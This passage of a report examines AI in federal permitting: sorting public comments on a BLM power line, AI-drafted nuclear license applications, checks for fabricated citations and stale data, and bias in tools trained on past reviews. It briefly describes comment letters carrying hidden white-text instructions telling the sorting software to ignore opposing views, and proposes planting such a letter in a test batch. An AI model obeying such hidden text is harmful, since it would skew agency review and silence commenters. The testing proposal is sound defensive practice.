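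Another commenter asked BLM to keep solar development away from lakeshores, groundwater basins and occupied habitat of endangered species. The tool summarised this only as a request to expand the exclusion zones. Whoever writes BLM's replies should therefore work from the quotes and the paragraphs around them.

### Letters written by AI

AI also makes it easy to send comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation in Government Technology reported that more than 20,000 comments against a proposal by Southern California's air-quality agency came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The agency dropped the proposal. CiviClick's chief executive told Canary Media that the company hadn't used AI in that campaign, though it offers clients AI that personalizes messages.

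Planning Magazine reports that some San Francisco Bay Area residents say they never sent the comments on pollution rules submitted in their names. Officials elsewhere have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments that aim to block renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

Using AI to write one's own letter isn't fraud, unlike using another person's name without permission. In a survey experiment published in Big Data & Society (2026), people drafted public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier and raised the comments' quality ratings at every level of education, but it didn't improve the writers' understanding of the policy. Staff therefore shouldn't trust a letter because it reads well. They also shouldn't discard one because it sounds like AI, since a rancher might use a chatbot to describe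 a well that really is failing.

Agencies have long handled form letters by grouping identical copies and answering them once. AI can word every copy differently, which defeats simple matching. A tool like CommentNEPA could help, because it should identify roughly the same concern in 5,000 versions of one complaint. Staff can then answer the shared concern once and read the letters that add a new fact. If the answer depends on who the writer is, as when someone claims to own land on the route, staff should confirm that the named person sent the letter.

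A letter can also contain hidden text meant for the software, such as an instruction in white type to ignore all opposing views. BLM should test for this before it processes real letters.

### What critics want and how the developers reply

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, accepts that sorting tools may save agencies time, but says that public comments "are not just data points to be processed". It wants agencies to disclose when they use AI, keep human experts responsible for legal and scientific judgments, and avoid oversimplifying Tribal consultation, Indigenous knowledge and subsistence concerns. For example, a hunter's account of where caribou cross each spring might fit several topics or none, and a one-line paraphrase could omit the location.

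The developers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reply that CommentNEPA does only the initial sorting, so that experts can start on the substance as soon as letters arrive. Raab and colleagues acknowledge that careless use could lead to lawsuits, lost trust and fewer comments, and designed the log partly because of these risks.

That meets the demand about responsibility better than the one about disclosure, because agency staff can inspect the log but commenters can't. PNNL can't decide for BLM what to tell the public, but BLM has good reason to disclose that software sorted the letters. Disclosure takes the agency almost no effort, and commenters who know about the sorting can check what happened to their own letters.

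Federal advice on processing public comments may be coming. In April 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements in agency procedure, announced a project on the subject, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). The Conference asked for the public's views in October. The project covers rulemaking, so permitting offices would have to adapt its advice.

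### Auditing a batch

For a batch of 3,000 letters, BLM could proceed as follows:

1. Count the letters and attachments that go in and come out. Each letter should have at least one concern, or a note explaining why it has none.
2. Set some letters aside for people to read in full, whatever the tool finds in them. These should include letters from Tribes, other agencies and the applicant, any with technical attachments, and the longest 5%.
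3. Have two experts separately bracket and sort 100 random letters from the rest without seeing the tool's output. At four comments a letter and five minutes a comment, this would take each expert about 33 hours. Compare the experts with each other first, to see how much agreement is realistic.
4. Score the tool by points, not sentences. For each point the experts found, record whether it reached the final summary and the right specialist, and whether it kept its meaning.
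5. Search for omissions. Have specialists compare another 300 random letters with the tool's lists of concerns, looking only for missing points that could change the analysis. If they find none, BLM can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the letters have such an omission. That could still mean nearly 30 letters.
6. Plant 20 invented letters in a copy of the batch, each with one decisive objection buried in a long text, and add another with hidden instructions. If the tool finds all 20 objections, its true miss rate for such letters could still be as high as 14%.
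7. Run a second model and read the letters on which the two disagree most. With the expert topic list, the four models that Najera and colleagues tested disagreed about support or opposition, or split among three or more topics, on 21% of comments. Two models can miss the same point, so this can't replace the random samples.
8. Decide in advance what counts as a failure. Losing one decisive objection should be enough. After a failure, revise the instructions, rerun every letter and draw new samples, because the old ones have already shaped the revision.
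9. Publish a table showing each letter's topics and where to find the reply, with a statement that AI did the first sort. Do this while BLM can still change the analysis, and give commenters a contact for reporting a missing point.

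## Using AI in nuclear licensing

NEPA lets BLM approve a harmful power line once it has studied the harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't license a reactor unless it has "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, as Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) explain in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The NRC also does a NEPA review of each new reactor, but its safety review is separate and has a different purpose.

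The applicant makes its case in a safety analysis report, which sets out what could go wrong at the plant, how likely each event is, what would follow, and how the design would prevent or contain it. NRC staff send back questions, called requests for additional information, and then write their own safety evaluation. The NRC's review of NuScale's small reactor design took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026).

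A mistake in an environmental review can lead to a lawsuit or leave a wetland unprotected, but a mistake in a nuclear safety analysis can be built into the plant and may have no effect for decades. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, engineers chose the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and the plant ran for about forty years before the tsunami struck. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, count both choices among the causes of the accident's severity.

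### Tools that assemble applications

In July 2025, the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced a project with Microsoft to generate the engineering and safety analysis reports for license applications. Staff give Microsoft's tool the design documents and calculations, and a language model drafts each section from the passages it retrieves.

Sinha Roy and colleagues plan to test the tool on DOME, a facility at the laboratory for experimental reactors. The Department of Energy has already approved a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, so they can compare the AI's version with it. They will first upload the source files by hand, then keep them in a linked database, and finally connect the tool to the project's live design data. The last step could stop a draft from describing a pipe that engineers have since changed. But the department, rather than the NRC, authorizes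 DOME, so success there wouldn't prove that the NRC would accept the result.

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a more advanced demonstration, in which Gordian, a tool from the startup Everstar, converted the department's safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a chapter of an NRC application. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Gordian produced the 208-page chapter in about a day, and that a team would need four to six weeks. Experts wrote instructions that made the model cite its sources, match the material to NRC rules and check its own output.

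A specialist who read the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that engineers would then correct. The National Association of Manufacturers' *AI Successfully Accelerates Nuclear License Application Process* quotes a more favorable assessment that praises the draft's "quality, rigor, and depth".

A department spokesperson also told Nuclear News that the tool needed work on distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750 degrees Celsius and must never exceed 800. A draft that gives 800 as the top of the normal range leaves out the 50-degree safety margin, even though the number itself appears in the source.

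Other companies sell tools for related tasks. Atomic Canyon began by helping the owners of existing reactors comply with regulations. In July 2025 it agreed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to automate parts of the review process for new reactors, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reported that the company released its assistant for operating plants in August 2026. Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data to support licensing, and Microsoft says the utility Southern Nuclear uses AI agents in its licensing and engineering work. As recently as 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), the industry's trade association, thought that regulatory applications of generative AI were "a bit further out".

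Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory want to automate the questions between the NRC and applicants. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) looked at more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews and found that 95% of the exchanges raised no issue that would block approval. AI agents would handle those exchanges, and the rest would still go through formal requests. Dave projects that a review would take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for NuScale. That would cut the time by 82%, though Dave gives the reduction as 65% in the conclusion.

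The 95% figure is also a judgment made in hindsight. A question about a valve may have turned out to be harmless because an engineer looked into it and had a good answer. The agents would have to recognize the other 5% before anyone had looked into the questions.

### What the NRC itself uses

The NRC's public inventory of AI uses, *How We Are Using SI*, had only four entries when the agency last reviewed it on November 6, 2026, and two of those were in operation. The table adds uses that NRC staff have described elsewhere.

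| Tool | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SimplifAI | Answering staff questions from NRC documents and drafting text | In use since August 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Routine administration and communication | In use |
| SimplifAI "companions" for power increases | Summarizing applications and comparing them with earlier ones | Tried on live applications in 2025; no separate inventory entry |
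| USAi | Secure access to several companies' models | Not yet in use |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government | Learning what general-purpose models can do | Not yet in use; tests on public data |
| Acceptance-review tool | Helping decide whether an application is complete enough to review | Announced for 2026 |
| AI agents | Not specified | Pilot announced for 2026 |

The inventory understates the variety of ways the NRC uses AI. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said in March 2026 that it had many more uses but had "rolled them up" into broad entries, and that most were still pilots. The last two rows come from an NRC list of plans for 2026, and neither has a separate entry in the November inventory. An outsider therefore can't tell from the inventory whether the NRC has used AI on a particular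 reactor's application.

The best public description of the tools at work is *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi), a set of slides an NRC branch chief presented in September 2025. A power uprate lets an existing reactor produce more power. The review covers about 120 technical areas, and the NRC wants to finish it in under a year. One version of SimplifAI helps project managers summarize the application and check that it has every required part. Another helps engineers compare the application with precedents and with questions the NRC has asked before.

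Nakanishi also shows a prompt that asks the model to sort the technical sections into three categories, under NRC guidance on how closely to review each one, and to explain each choice. This is much closer to a safety judgment than summarizing is, because an error could direct an engineer's attention to the wrong sections. If staff accept the model's sorting without judging the sections themselves, the use would seem to be high-impact under the White House budget office's test. Nakanishi insists in the slides on keeping a human in the loop, and according to the inventory, AI won't replace professional judgment.

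Sall said in June that AI was shortening reviews, Graham reported, but the claim is hard to check. The NRC has become faster. It scheduled 27 months for the construction permit of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming and needed 18, according to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. But it also finished two permits for Kairos Power three and four months early, before SimplifAI existed. AI may have helped with the later reviews, but the schedule figures don't show how much of the time saved was due to AI and how much to new deadlines and procedures.

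### The 2025 order and the time left for checking

The deadlines come from *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, and that was published in the Federal Register. It directs the NRC to adopt rules that require a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. The NRC is to set shorter deadlines where it can.

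The order gave the NRC until November 23, 2026 to finish the rules. In March, officials said they were on target (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*). The main reactor-licensing rule, 553 pages long, was still a proposal in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). By September, the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

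The time limits already affect reviews, though. The NRC has scheduled 18 months for the Long Mott reactors, 17 months for a small reactor at Clinch River, and 12 months for renewing the Hatch plant's license. The order also calls for caps on the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants, and GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, reports that the NRC's 2026 fee rule includes them. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC can't bill the applicant for more checking.

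NuScale's review took 250,000 hours. Finishing that much work within the 18-month limit would take about 93 people working on nothing else, at 1,800 hours a year each. The review averaged about eight pages an hour. At that pace, an NRC reviewer would need about 26 hours to review the 208 pages that Everstar's tool wrote in a day. Later designs may need much less review, but a tool that only speeds up writing doesn't reduce the time needed to read an application, and will add to it if applications get longer.

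The order also directs the NRC to cut staff but allows the teams that license new reactors to grow. In June 2026, GAO (2026) said the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations GAO identified in 2025, and that having enough knowledgeable staff for license reviews was still a concern. Energy Central reported that NRC Commissioner Crowell told senators that doing more work with fewer resources was an "unsustainable dynamic". Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Energy, replied in effect that the NRC would almost certainly grow. At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), supporters of the changes argued that licensing would be faster with fewer people because Congress had made the process more efficient.

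Nieh told Murphy that the NRC would take more time if it needed to and "will not issue a decision if it's not safe". It is less clear how easily the NRC could take that time, because under the order the rules should pause the deadline only for "applicant failure", which the order doesn't define. An error that an AI tool put into the application would arguably qualify, but a reviewer who wants another month to recheck an analysis that looks sound would have a weaker case.

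### Does writing the analysis help find its faults?

Supporters of using AI point out that much of a license application is not new. The American Public Power Association says licensing reports are slow and expensive to produce because developers have to compile safety data and language from many places. Sinha Roy and colleagues expect AI to take over repetitive drafting so that safety analysts can concentrate on oversight. The Department of Energy likewise wants to move its experts from writing to "refinement and review".

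Guerra and Khlaaf think this misunderstands the purpose of the documents, which they say exist so that the people responsible for a plant's risks "should understand and control them". Engineers who write a safety case have to work out why the plant is safe, and may discover that it isn't. If a model writes the case, they skip that work. The model's text can also look compliant while misstating a dose limit or leaving out a hazard, and the engineers may trust it too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

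The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* asks the federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting altogether. It bases this on a NASA review from March 2025, which found no good evidence that language models can write safety arguments. The NASA researchers also warned that automation changes the human's job in a way that might "set the human up to fail".

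Some of their other evidence is weak. They cite a quiz on which GPT-4o and Claude got fewer than half the answers right, but it tested the models' memory, whereas Gordian answers from documents. They compare those scores with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, which is a different measure. They also cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, but it used tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The argument about understanding doesn't depend on these numbers. It would apply even to a model that made few mistakes, because somebody still has to know the plant well enough to run it and to notice when its design no longer fits its surroundings.

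Guerra and Khlaaf also worry that commercial models could leak sensitive designs to hackers or to countries seeking weapons. Everstar's demonstration avoided the problem by using public documents. The next phase will use real applicants' files, so it will need a secure system.

### An earthquake analysis moved to a new site

A hypothetical case shows where each side is right. A company has a licensed reactor on firm soil and wants to build the same design on hard rock in another state. Its AI tool finds the earthquake analysis from the first application and copies it into the new one.

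In this kind of analysis, engineers first estimate how strongly the ground could shake at the site, both for slow swaying and for fast vibration. They then calculate how the building would pass that motion on to each floor, and check that the equipment there would keep working. The first step depends on the site, and the other two depend mostly on the design, although the ground under the building also affects how it moves.

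The design can withstand a peak ground acceleration of 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity. The peak was 0.2 g at the old site and is 0.25 g at the new one. The AI draft gives these figures correctly and concludes that, because 0.25 is less than 0.3, the earlier analysis still applies.

Earthquakes tend to shake hard rock faster than soil. At around 25 vibrations a second, the new site's motion is stronger than the design assumed, even though its overall peak is lower. Vibration that fast does little to a heavy building, but it can make the contacts of an electrical relay flicker open and shut. An emergency cooling pump that relies on that relay to start might not start after an earthquake.

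The supporters are right about most of this document. The tool can safely copy the building's dimensions, the relay's specifications and the method of calculation if an engineer checks them, and this could save weeks. A few lines of ordinary code could also catch the fault by comparing the two sites' shaking at every frequency and flagging the excess.

But someone has to know that the comparison is needed. An engineer writing the section from scratch would probably plot the new site's shaking against the design's limits and see where the lines cross. The critics are right in this case that an engineer editing the AI's draft may not think to do this, because the draft's sentence is true, its two numbers are correct and its citation works.

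The NRC's tools could make the fault easier or harder to find. A search for precedents would show that the section matches one the NRC has already accepted, which could reassure reviewers without showing that the section is correct. A model that recommends how closely to review each section might suggest a lighter review if the text includes "unchanged from the approved design". The 2025 order limits the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", and a copied analysis would not appear to meet that standard.

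If the Department of Energy or the Defense Department had tested the first reactor, the order would also have the NRC look only at risks from the new use. At a hearing in May, senators questioned how the NRC would guard against the risks of relying on those departments' data, according to FedScoop. A new site ought to count as a new use, but only if a reviewer sees that the move affects the relay.

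An NRC earthquake specialist would probably catch this mismatch, since the same problem has come up before at hard-rock sites. A less familiar one might get through. Banning AI would not prevent such mismatches, because engineers also copy old analyses, and the order encourages standardized applications that will give them more to copy.

A narrower rule would do more good. It would let AI assemble the descriptions but require the engineer responsible for an analysis to write the argument that it still applies. The argument should list every condition the old analysis relied on, such as the type of ground, and show that each one holds at the new site. NRC staff could then ask SimplifAI how the sites differ before asking how closely the applications match.

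### No published error rates

None of the companies, laboratories or agencies described here appears to have published an error rate for an AI tool in nuclear licensing. The only public evidence on Gordian's accuracy is expert opinions of one chapter and the admission about safety limits. Dave estimates time and money, and the NRC reports what its tools are for. The critics have no error rate either. DraftNEPABench measured accuracy, but only for environmental drafts.

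The Idaho test could supply the first real figures. Sinha Roy and colleagues intend to check facts and units, see whether repeated runs agree, and use reviewers who had no part in the approved analysis. In March 2026 the test was still a plan, with no results. However, the team will choose the source documents with help from the approved analysis and the people who wrote it, so the test won't show whether the tool can detect a missing source. The project will also count as a success if Department of Energy staff find the document acceptable in a mock review, but they might miss an error buried in it.

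The team could close both gaps by deliberately adding errors to the source files. It could remove one calculation, swap a safety limit with an operating range, and carry over an earthquake analysis from a site with different ground conditions. It should then count how many errors the tool flags and how many of the remaining ones the mock reviewers catch. It should also give the same altered files to engineers who write the same sections by hand.

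## Checking for fabricated sources, stale data and inherited bias

An AI-written section of the power line's EIS can go wrong in at least six ways, and a check that catches one kind of fault usually misses the others. Opening every link in the reference list, for example, won't reveal that the draft skipped a wetland. NEPA requires agencies to ensure the "professional integrity, including scientific integrity" of their environmental documents and to use "reliable data and resources". The Center for Biological Diversity (2026) pointed this out to the Interior Department in *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay*, from a case described below.

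The same checks apply to text from consultants and applicants. According to the law firm Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), the NEPA rules Interior adopted in February 2026 give applicants more scope to prepare environmental documents themselves. BLM will therefore receive more drafts written with AI tools it didn't choose.

| Fault | How it shows itself | Check that finds it | Who can do it |
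|---|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | No catalog entry, or a real author beside an unknown title | Match the title, every author, the year and the journal, for every reference | Software; a person settles near-matches |
| A real source that does not support the claim | The link works, but the finding isn't on the cited page | Put the source's own words beside the claim | Software finds the passage; an expert judges it |
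| Outdated law or data | A repealed rule, or a survey that a newer one replaced | Compare citations with a dated list of current law; record when each data set was collected | Software flags; a lawyer or specialist decides |
| Generic text | No place names, measurements or dates | Remove the project's name and ask whether the text would fit another site | Software flags; an expert supplies the facts |
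| A missing effect or alternative | Often nothing visible in the draft | Compare the draft with a list drawn up from other documents | Mostly an expert |
| Figures that disagree | Two values for one quantity | Extract every figure with its unit and subject, and redo the sums | Software finds the conflict; a specialist finds the right value |

The software checks should come first, so that specialists don't spend time looking up journal titles. The checks should run again after each revision, because a late edit can bring back an outdated figure.

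### References that lead nowhere

The best-known American case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which a White House commission released in May 2025. Futurism reported that the news site NOTUS had found at least seven sources in the report that did not exist. A Washington Post review, carried in the Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, counted 522 footnotes, at least 37 of which appeared more than once, and found at least 21 dead links. Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker that points to OpenAI's software. That makes AI use very likely, though Futurism cautions that there is no definitive proof the health department used it.

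Simple software would have caught the repeated footnotes and dead links, but might well have missed the invented studies. Fewer than half of the footnotes had links, so a link checker would have skipped the rest. One nonexistent study, on overprescribing steroids to children with asthma, had the same first author as a similar article that *Pediatrics* published in 2017. A program that accepts the closest match would have passed it even though the co-authors were different, so the check has to compare every field.

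White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" for the false references in the MAHA report and said they did not negate its substance. That is hard to accept for the asthma finding. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) found that the updated version replaced the false references and reworded some findings. The original estimated that doctors overprescribe in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the cited paper, called this an "overgeneralization" of the real research, and the update dropped the figures, according to PolitiFact.

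A permit office that finds a false reference should remove both the reference and the claim it supports, then look for anything else in the document that relies on that claim. It should not search for a new source to support the same sentence, because that would mean deciding on the conclusion before seeing the evidence.

In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it. At least six of the draft's 67 sources were fabricated, according to a civil rights group cited by Rest of World, and that was enough to sink the whole document without anyone showing that the other 61 were bad. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations "without proper verification".

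Fabrications are often rarer than that, so spot checks are a poor way to catch them. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the research papers caught in one tracking effort had only one or two false references among several dozen. Suppose the power line's EIS has 300 references and two are invented. A random sample of 30 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Software can look up all 300 quickly, so there is no good reason to sample at this stage.

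Many of the sources in an EIS are consultants' surveys, old agency reports and letters that no catalog lists. A missing catalog entry doesn't show that one of these is fabricated, so someone has to obtain the file. The simplest rule is that a draft may cite only what is already in the project folder. If the model cites a 2019 raptor survey that nobody can produce, the citation comes out.

Quotations need their own check. A 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government included an invented quote from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Software can search the judgment for the exact words, but a lawyer still has to read the surrounding text. After a similar problem with Deloitte, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador began requiring bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI", Rest of World reported. BLM could ask the same of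 the consultants who write for it.

### Whether it has happened in a permit review

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly shown that a named US permit document contains AI-fabricated sources. The closest thing is testimony from Schramm (2026), who warned in *Beyond the hype*, a talk at a May conference of environmental professionals, that agencies were already receiving AI-generated reports with fabricated citations, wrong references to regulations, and text that wasn't about the site.

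Schramm works at ESA, the consulting firm that offers the exclusion chatbot, and is well placed to hear of such cases. But the slides don't identify any report or agency or give a count, so a manager can't tell from them whether the problem affects one document in ten or one in a thousand.

The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring. Reporters went through the children's health report line by line because it was a prominent White House document. An environmental assessment for a gravel pit gets no such attention. Some documents never become public, so Zapatka and Landau recommend that all agencies publish their exclusion determinations. Fabrications have reached other parts of government. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reported that a federal judge found that the health department had built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist.

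Opponents of a project can make the same mistakes. *Anti-renewables group uses AI in government inquiry submissions* (Pam, 2025) is a repost of a blog's account of an Australian charity that campaigns against wind and solar power. This is thin evidence, but BLM can check a commenter's references with very little effort before relying on them.

### Real sources and claims they do not support

Tuquero also found that the children's health report mischaracterized some real papers. These errors are harder to catch because a search for the reference will find it. A draft for the power line might state that herons ignore transmission towers and cite a real study that looked at shorter towers, or that found only that herons returned to one nest site after construction.

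The check uses a table with one row per factual claim. Each row gives the sentence in the draft, the cited page, and the words on that page that are supposed to support the claim. A language model can fill in the table, and ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words are on the page. A second model can then mark the rows that look doubtful. The biologist decides whether a finding about one kind of tower applies to another, because that judgment requires knowledge of herons.

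An office with little time should start with the claims that support a conclusion, such as "no significant effect", and with every number that someone will use in a calculation. Reviewers can also use the table to find claims with no source, which a reference check misses because it starts from the references.

An older EIS cited for a fact may only have repeated a figure from another document, so the checker should trace the figure to its original source. Otherwise, one mistaken nest count could appear in five reviews and look like five independent pieces of evidence.

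### Law and data past their date

BLM's files in the second PermitAI collection end in May 2024, when the White House's NEPA regulations still guided every agency. A draft modeled on those files could cite a repealed regulation and still pass a check for fabrication if it quoted the regulation accurately and linked to an archived copy.

Software can catch citations to outdated rules if a lawyer maintains a dated list of the statutes, rules and handbooks in force. The list must be updated often. Interior issued new rules and a new handbook in February 2026, and Congress changed the statute in December, so a list from January would now be wrong in several places. The lawyer also has to settle which rules govern a review that began before a change, since the newest rule doesn't always apply.

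A report published in 2025 may use bird counts from 2013, so the file should record each data set's collection date as well as its publication date. Software can then flag every data set older than a limit the specialists choose. The limits should differ by subject, because a forty-year-old map of the bedrock under the tower foundations may still be fine, while a three-year-old nest count may be useless if a fire has since burned the valley.

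### Text that would fit any site

Schramm's slides include a made-up example of what the talk calls "AI slop", a paragraph that says four times in different ways that wetlands are important. It predicts "some impacts" and says mitigation will reduce them. It doesn't give the name or size of any wetland, and it describes the laws only as those "that apply to wetlands in this area".

Few current models would write that badly, but a more fluent version could be just as uninformative. A reviewer can test a paragraph by covering the project's name. If the rest would be equally true of a pipeline two states away, the paragraph contains no analysis of this site.

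Software can help by counting the place names, measurements and dates in each paragraph, and by comparing the text with earlier reviews to find nearly identical passages. Some matches will be harmless, since a definition of a wetland ought to be the same everywhere. A high count doesn't show that a paragraph's analysis is specific to the site, because a model can add the names of local creeks to generic text. The specialist has to ask what the paragraph concludes, and which fact about this river led to that conclusion.

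### What is missing and what does not add up

To find a missing effect, the checker needs a list that didn't come from the draft. The company's construction plan is a good place to start. Staff can make a grid with everything the company would build or use (such as access roads, herbicide and helicopter flights) down the side, and soil, water, wildlife and neighbors across the top. They then fill every square with either a page number in the EIS or a reason why there is no effect.

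Software can fill in the page numbers, flag empty squares and suggest extra rows, but it can't guarantee that the list is complete. In tortoise country, a biologist would know that ravens perch and nest on transmission towers and eat young tortoises. If the grid omits raven perches, every square can be full and the draft will still miss one of the line's more serious effects.

Alternatives need a similar check. A program can collect every route or design that the public, other agencies or the company's own engineers proposed, and confirm that the EIS either studies each one or explains why it was rejected. The planner and the lawyer should judge whether the explanation is reasonable.

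Software is best suited to finding conflicting figures. An eighty-mile transmission line with towers 1,000 feet apart has about 420 towers. If the soil section uses 420 and the bird section uses 380, one of them doesn't describe the actual project. A program can extract every figure, group those that describe the same thing and redo the arithmetic.

Schramm adds that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can detect unsupported conclusions and contradictions between sections. The slides include no test results, so an office should first test a model on a document with known faults. The office has a strong incentive to find such problems before publication, because the project's opponents can run the same models on the published EIS.

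### A data center approved on a solar farm's review

Every figure and reference in a review can be genuine and still describe the wrong project. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) says it approved a solar plant of up to 19 megawatts on about 76 acres near Boulder City, Nevada, in 2023. The developer later asked to put a data center there instead. BLM agreed in June 2026 without writing a new environmental assessment, according to its *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*.

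BLM relied on a "determination of NEPA adequacy", a document in which staff explain why an existing review already covers a new proposal. Published accounts of the case do not mention any use of AI in the review. The case is relevant because tools like SearchNEPA make old reviews much easier to find, and so easier to reuse.

On September 1, the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a body of administrative judges inside the department, temporarily halted the project while it considers appeals from Boulder City and environmental groups. One judge found persuasive evidence that BLM had acted "arbitrarily or capriciously" in treating the two projects as substantially the same (Solis, 2026, *Judge halts data center construction on public land*). So far, the board has found only that the challengers are likely to win. KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026)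 still described the project as disputed on December 2.

The comparison below comes from the Center for Biological Diversity's appeal. The center is a party to the dispute, but it takes most of the figures from BLM's and the developer's own documents.

| | Solar plant (2023 review) | Data center (2026 approval) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generates up to 19 megawatts | Uses 167 megawatts |
| Battery storage | Up to 35 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
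| Main structures | Low panels over open ground | Four buildings of 300,000 square feet each |
| Water for construction | About 8 million gallons in total | 500,000 gallons a day |
| Expected life | 30 years | At least 50 years |

At those rates, the data center's builders would use the solar plant's entire construction supply in 16 days.

BLM had reasons to think the old review was enough. It called the data center "essentially like" the solar plant because both were industrial projects on the same site with the same access road. The water would come from treated sewage that otherwise evaporates in ponds. Noise might matter little beside a quarry, a highway and a shooting range. Some of this may be right, but the developer's plan allows for buying water elsewhere if the treatment plant can't supply it, and the center argues that no one had estimated how loud the data center would be. The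 2023 review also didn't consider a smaller data center or a different site for one, because nobody had proposed a data center yet.

Checking figures against each other can miss errors. According to Beatty Wozniak, BLM described both a 12-month solar build and an 18-month data center build as taking "12 to 18 months". The board said this masked a 50% increase in construction impacts. A program looking for conflicting numbers would have found none, so someone had to go back to the two construction plans to find the problem. The opponents' appeal also gives inconsistent construction times for the data center, up to 12 months on one page and 12 to 18 on another. Its estimate of more than 560 acre-feet of water for construction assumes 12 months. At 18 months and the same daily rate, the estimate would be about 840 acre-feet.

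Before reusing a review, staff should list the differences between the projects, as with the earthquake analysis moved to a new site. For each difference, they should find the page in the old review where someone studied its effects. If there is no such page, the agency needs new analysis. For the pole replacement, the list may be short and reuse may be appropriate.

Agencies made this mistake long before they had AI. In 2004, a federal appeals court upheld the same board's rejection of a BLM decision because the oil and gas review BLM had relied on didn't cover the greater effects of a newer way of extracting gas. Relying on an old review may not even save time, since a new assessment takes about a year and Beatty Wozniak advises developers to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal.

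### How old reviews can bias a tool

Reusing a single review carries over its assumptions, but a tool that searches or learns from thousands of reviews can carry over the habits of the agencies that wrote them.

Those reviews record what agencies chose to study and what they approved. A company that gave up on a bad route before applying may have left no document behind. An EIS normally doesn't show whether its predictions came true, because agencies finish it before construction starts. A model given hundreds of findings of "no significant effect" on groundwater learns what agencies usually conclude about groundwater. If agencies have been too optimistic for decades, the model's draft will probably be too optimistic as well, and it can cite many past findings as support.

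Nearly all the energy reviews that Zapatka and Landau counted came from BLM and the Department of Energy, so a tool built on the same collection might treat those two agencies' customs as the normal way to write a section.

The tool will find little text about places and people that past reviews neglected. If the power line passes a well-studied national monument and then a small settlement that no EIS has ever mentioned, the tool can write four detailed pages about the monument and one vague paragraph about the settlement. A reader may then infer that the line matters less to the people living there. Tribal knowledge that elders pass on by word of mouth won't be in the collection, and agencies sometimes keep the location of sacred sites out of public documents to protect the sites.

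All of this is plausible, and the uneven coverage is documented, but there seems to be no published test showing that a permitting tool treats some places or groups worse as a result. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, lists algorithmic bias among the complex questions that AI raises for environmental reviews. The nearest demonstrated case is from another field. The 2025 paper on language models and American climate opinions, cited earlier, concluded that models systematically misrepresent what Americans think. That is a good reason to test permitting tools, but it doesn't show how they describe a wetland or a village.

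An agency could run such a test itself. Specialists would choose ten places that past reviews cover thoroughly and ten that they barely mention, and agree on 100 real effects of a project in each group. The tool would then draft the sections. If it missed 10 effects in the well-covered places and 25 in the others, the true gap in miss rates could plausibly be from 5 to 25 percentage points, assuming each effect is independent. Staff should draft the same sections by hand, because they may neglect the same places. If they do, the problem lies at least partly in the record, and replacing the software won't fix it.

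In a second test, the office gives the tool two copies of a project file that differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the analysis, such as the name of the county or the lead agency. The office runs each copy several times, because a model's drafts vary even when the input is the same, and compares the effects listed and the strength of the conclusions. A consistent difference between the two sets of drafts would show bias.

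Until someone publishes such results, the draft should state which agencies, places and years each search covered. It should also distinguish "we found no record of burial sites" from "a survey found no burial sites". The first is a reason to send the archaeologist to look and to ask the Tribe.

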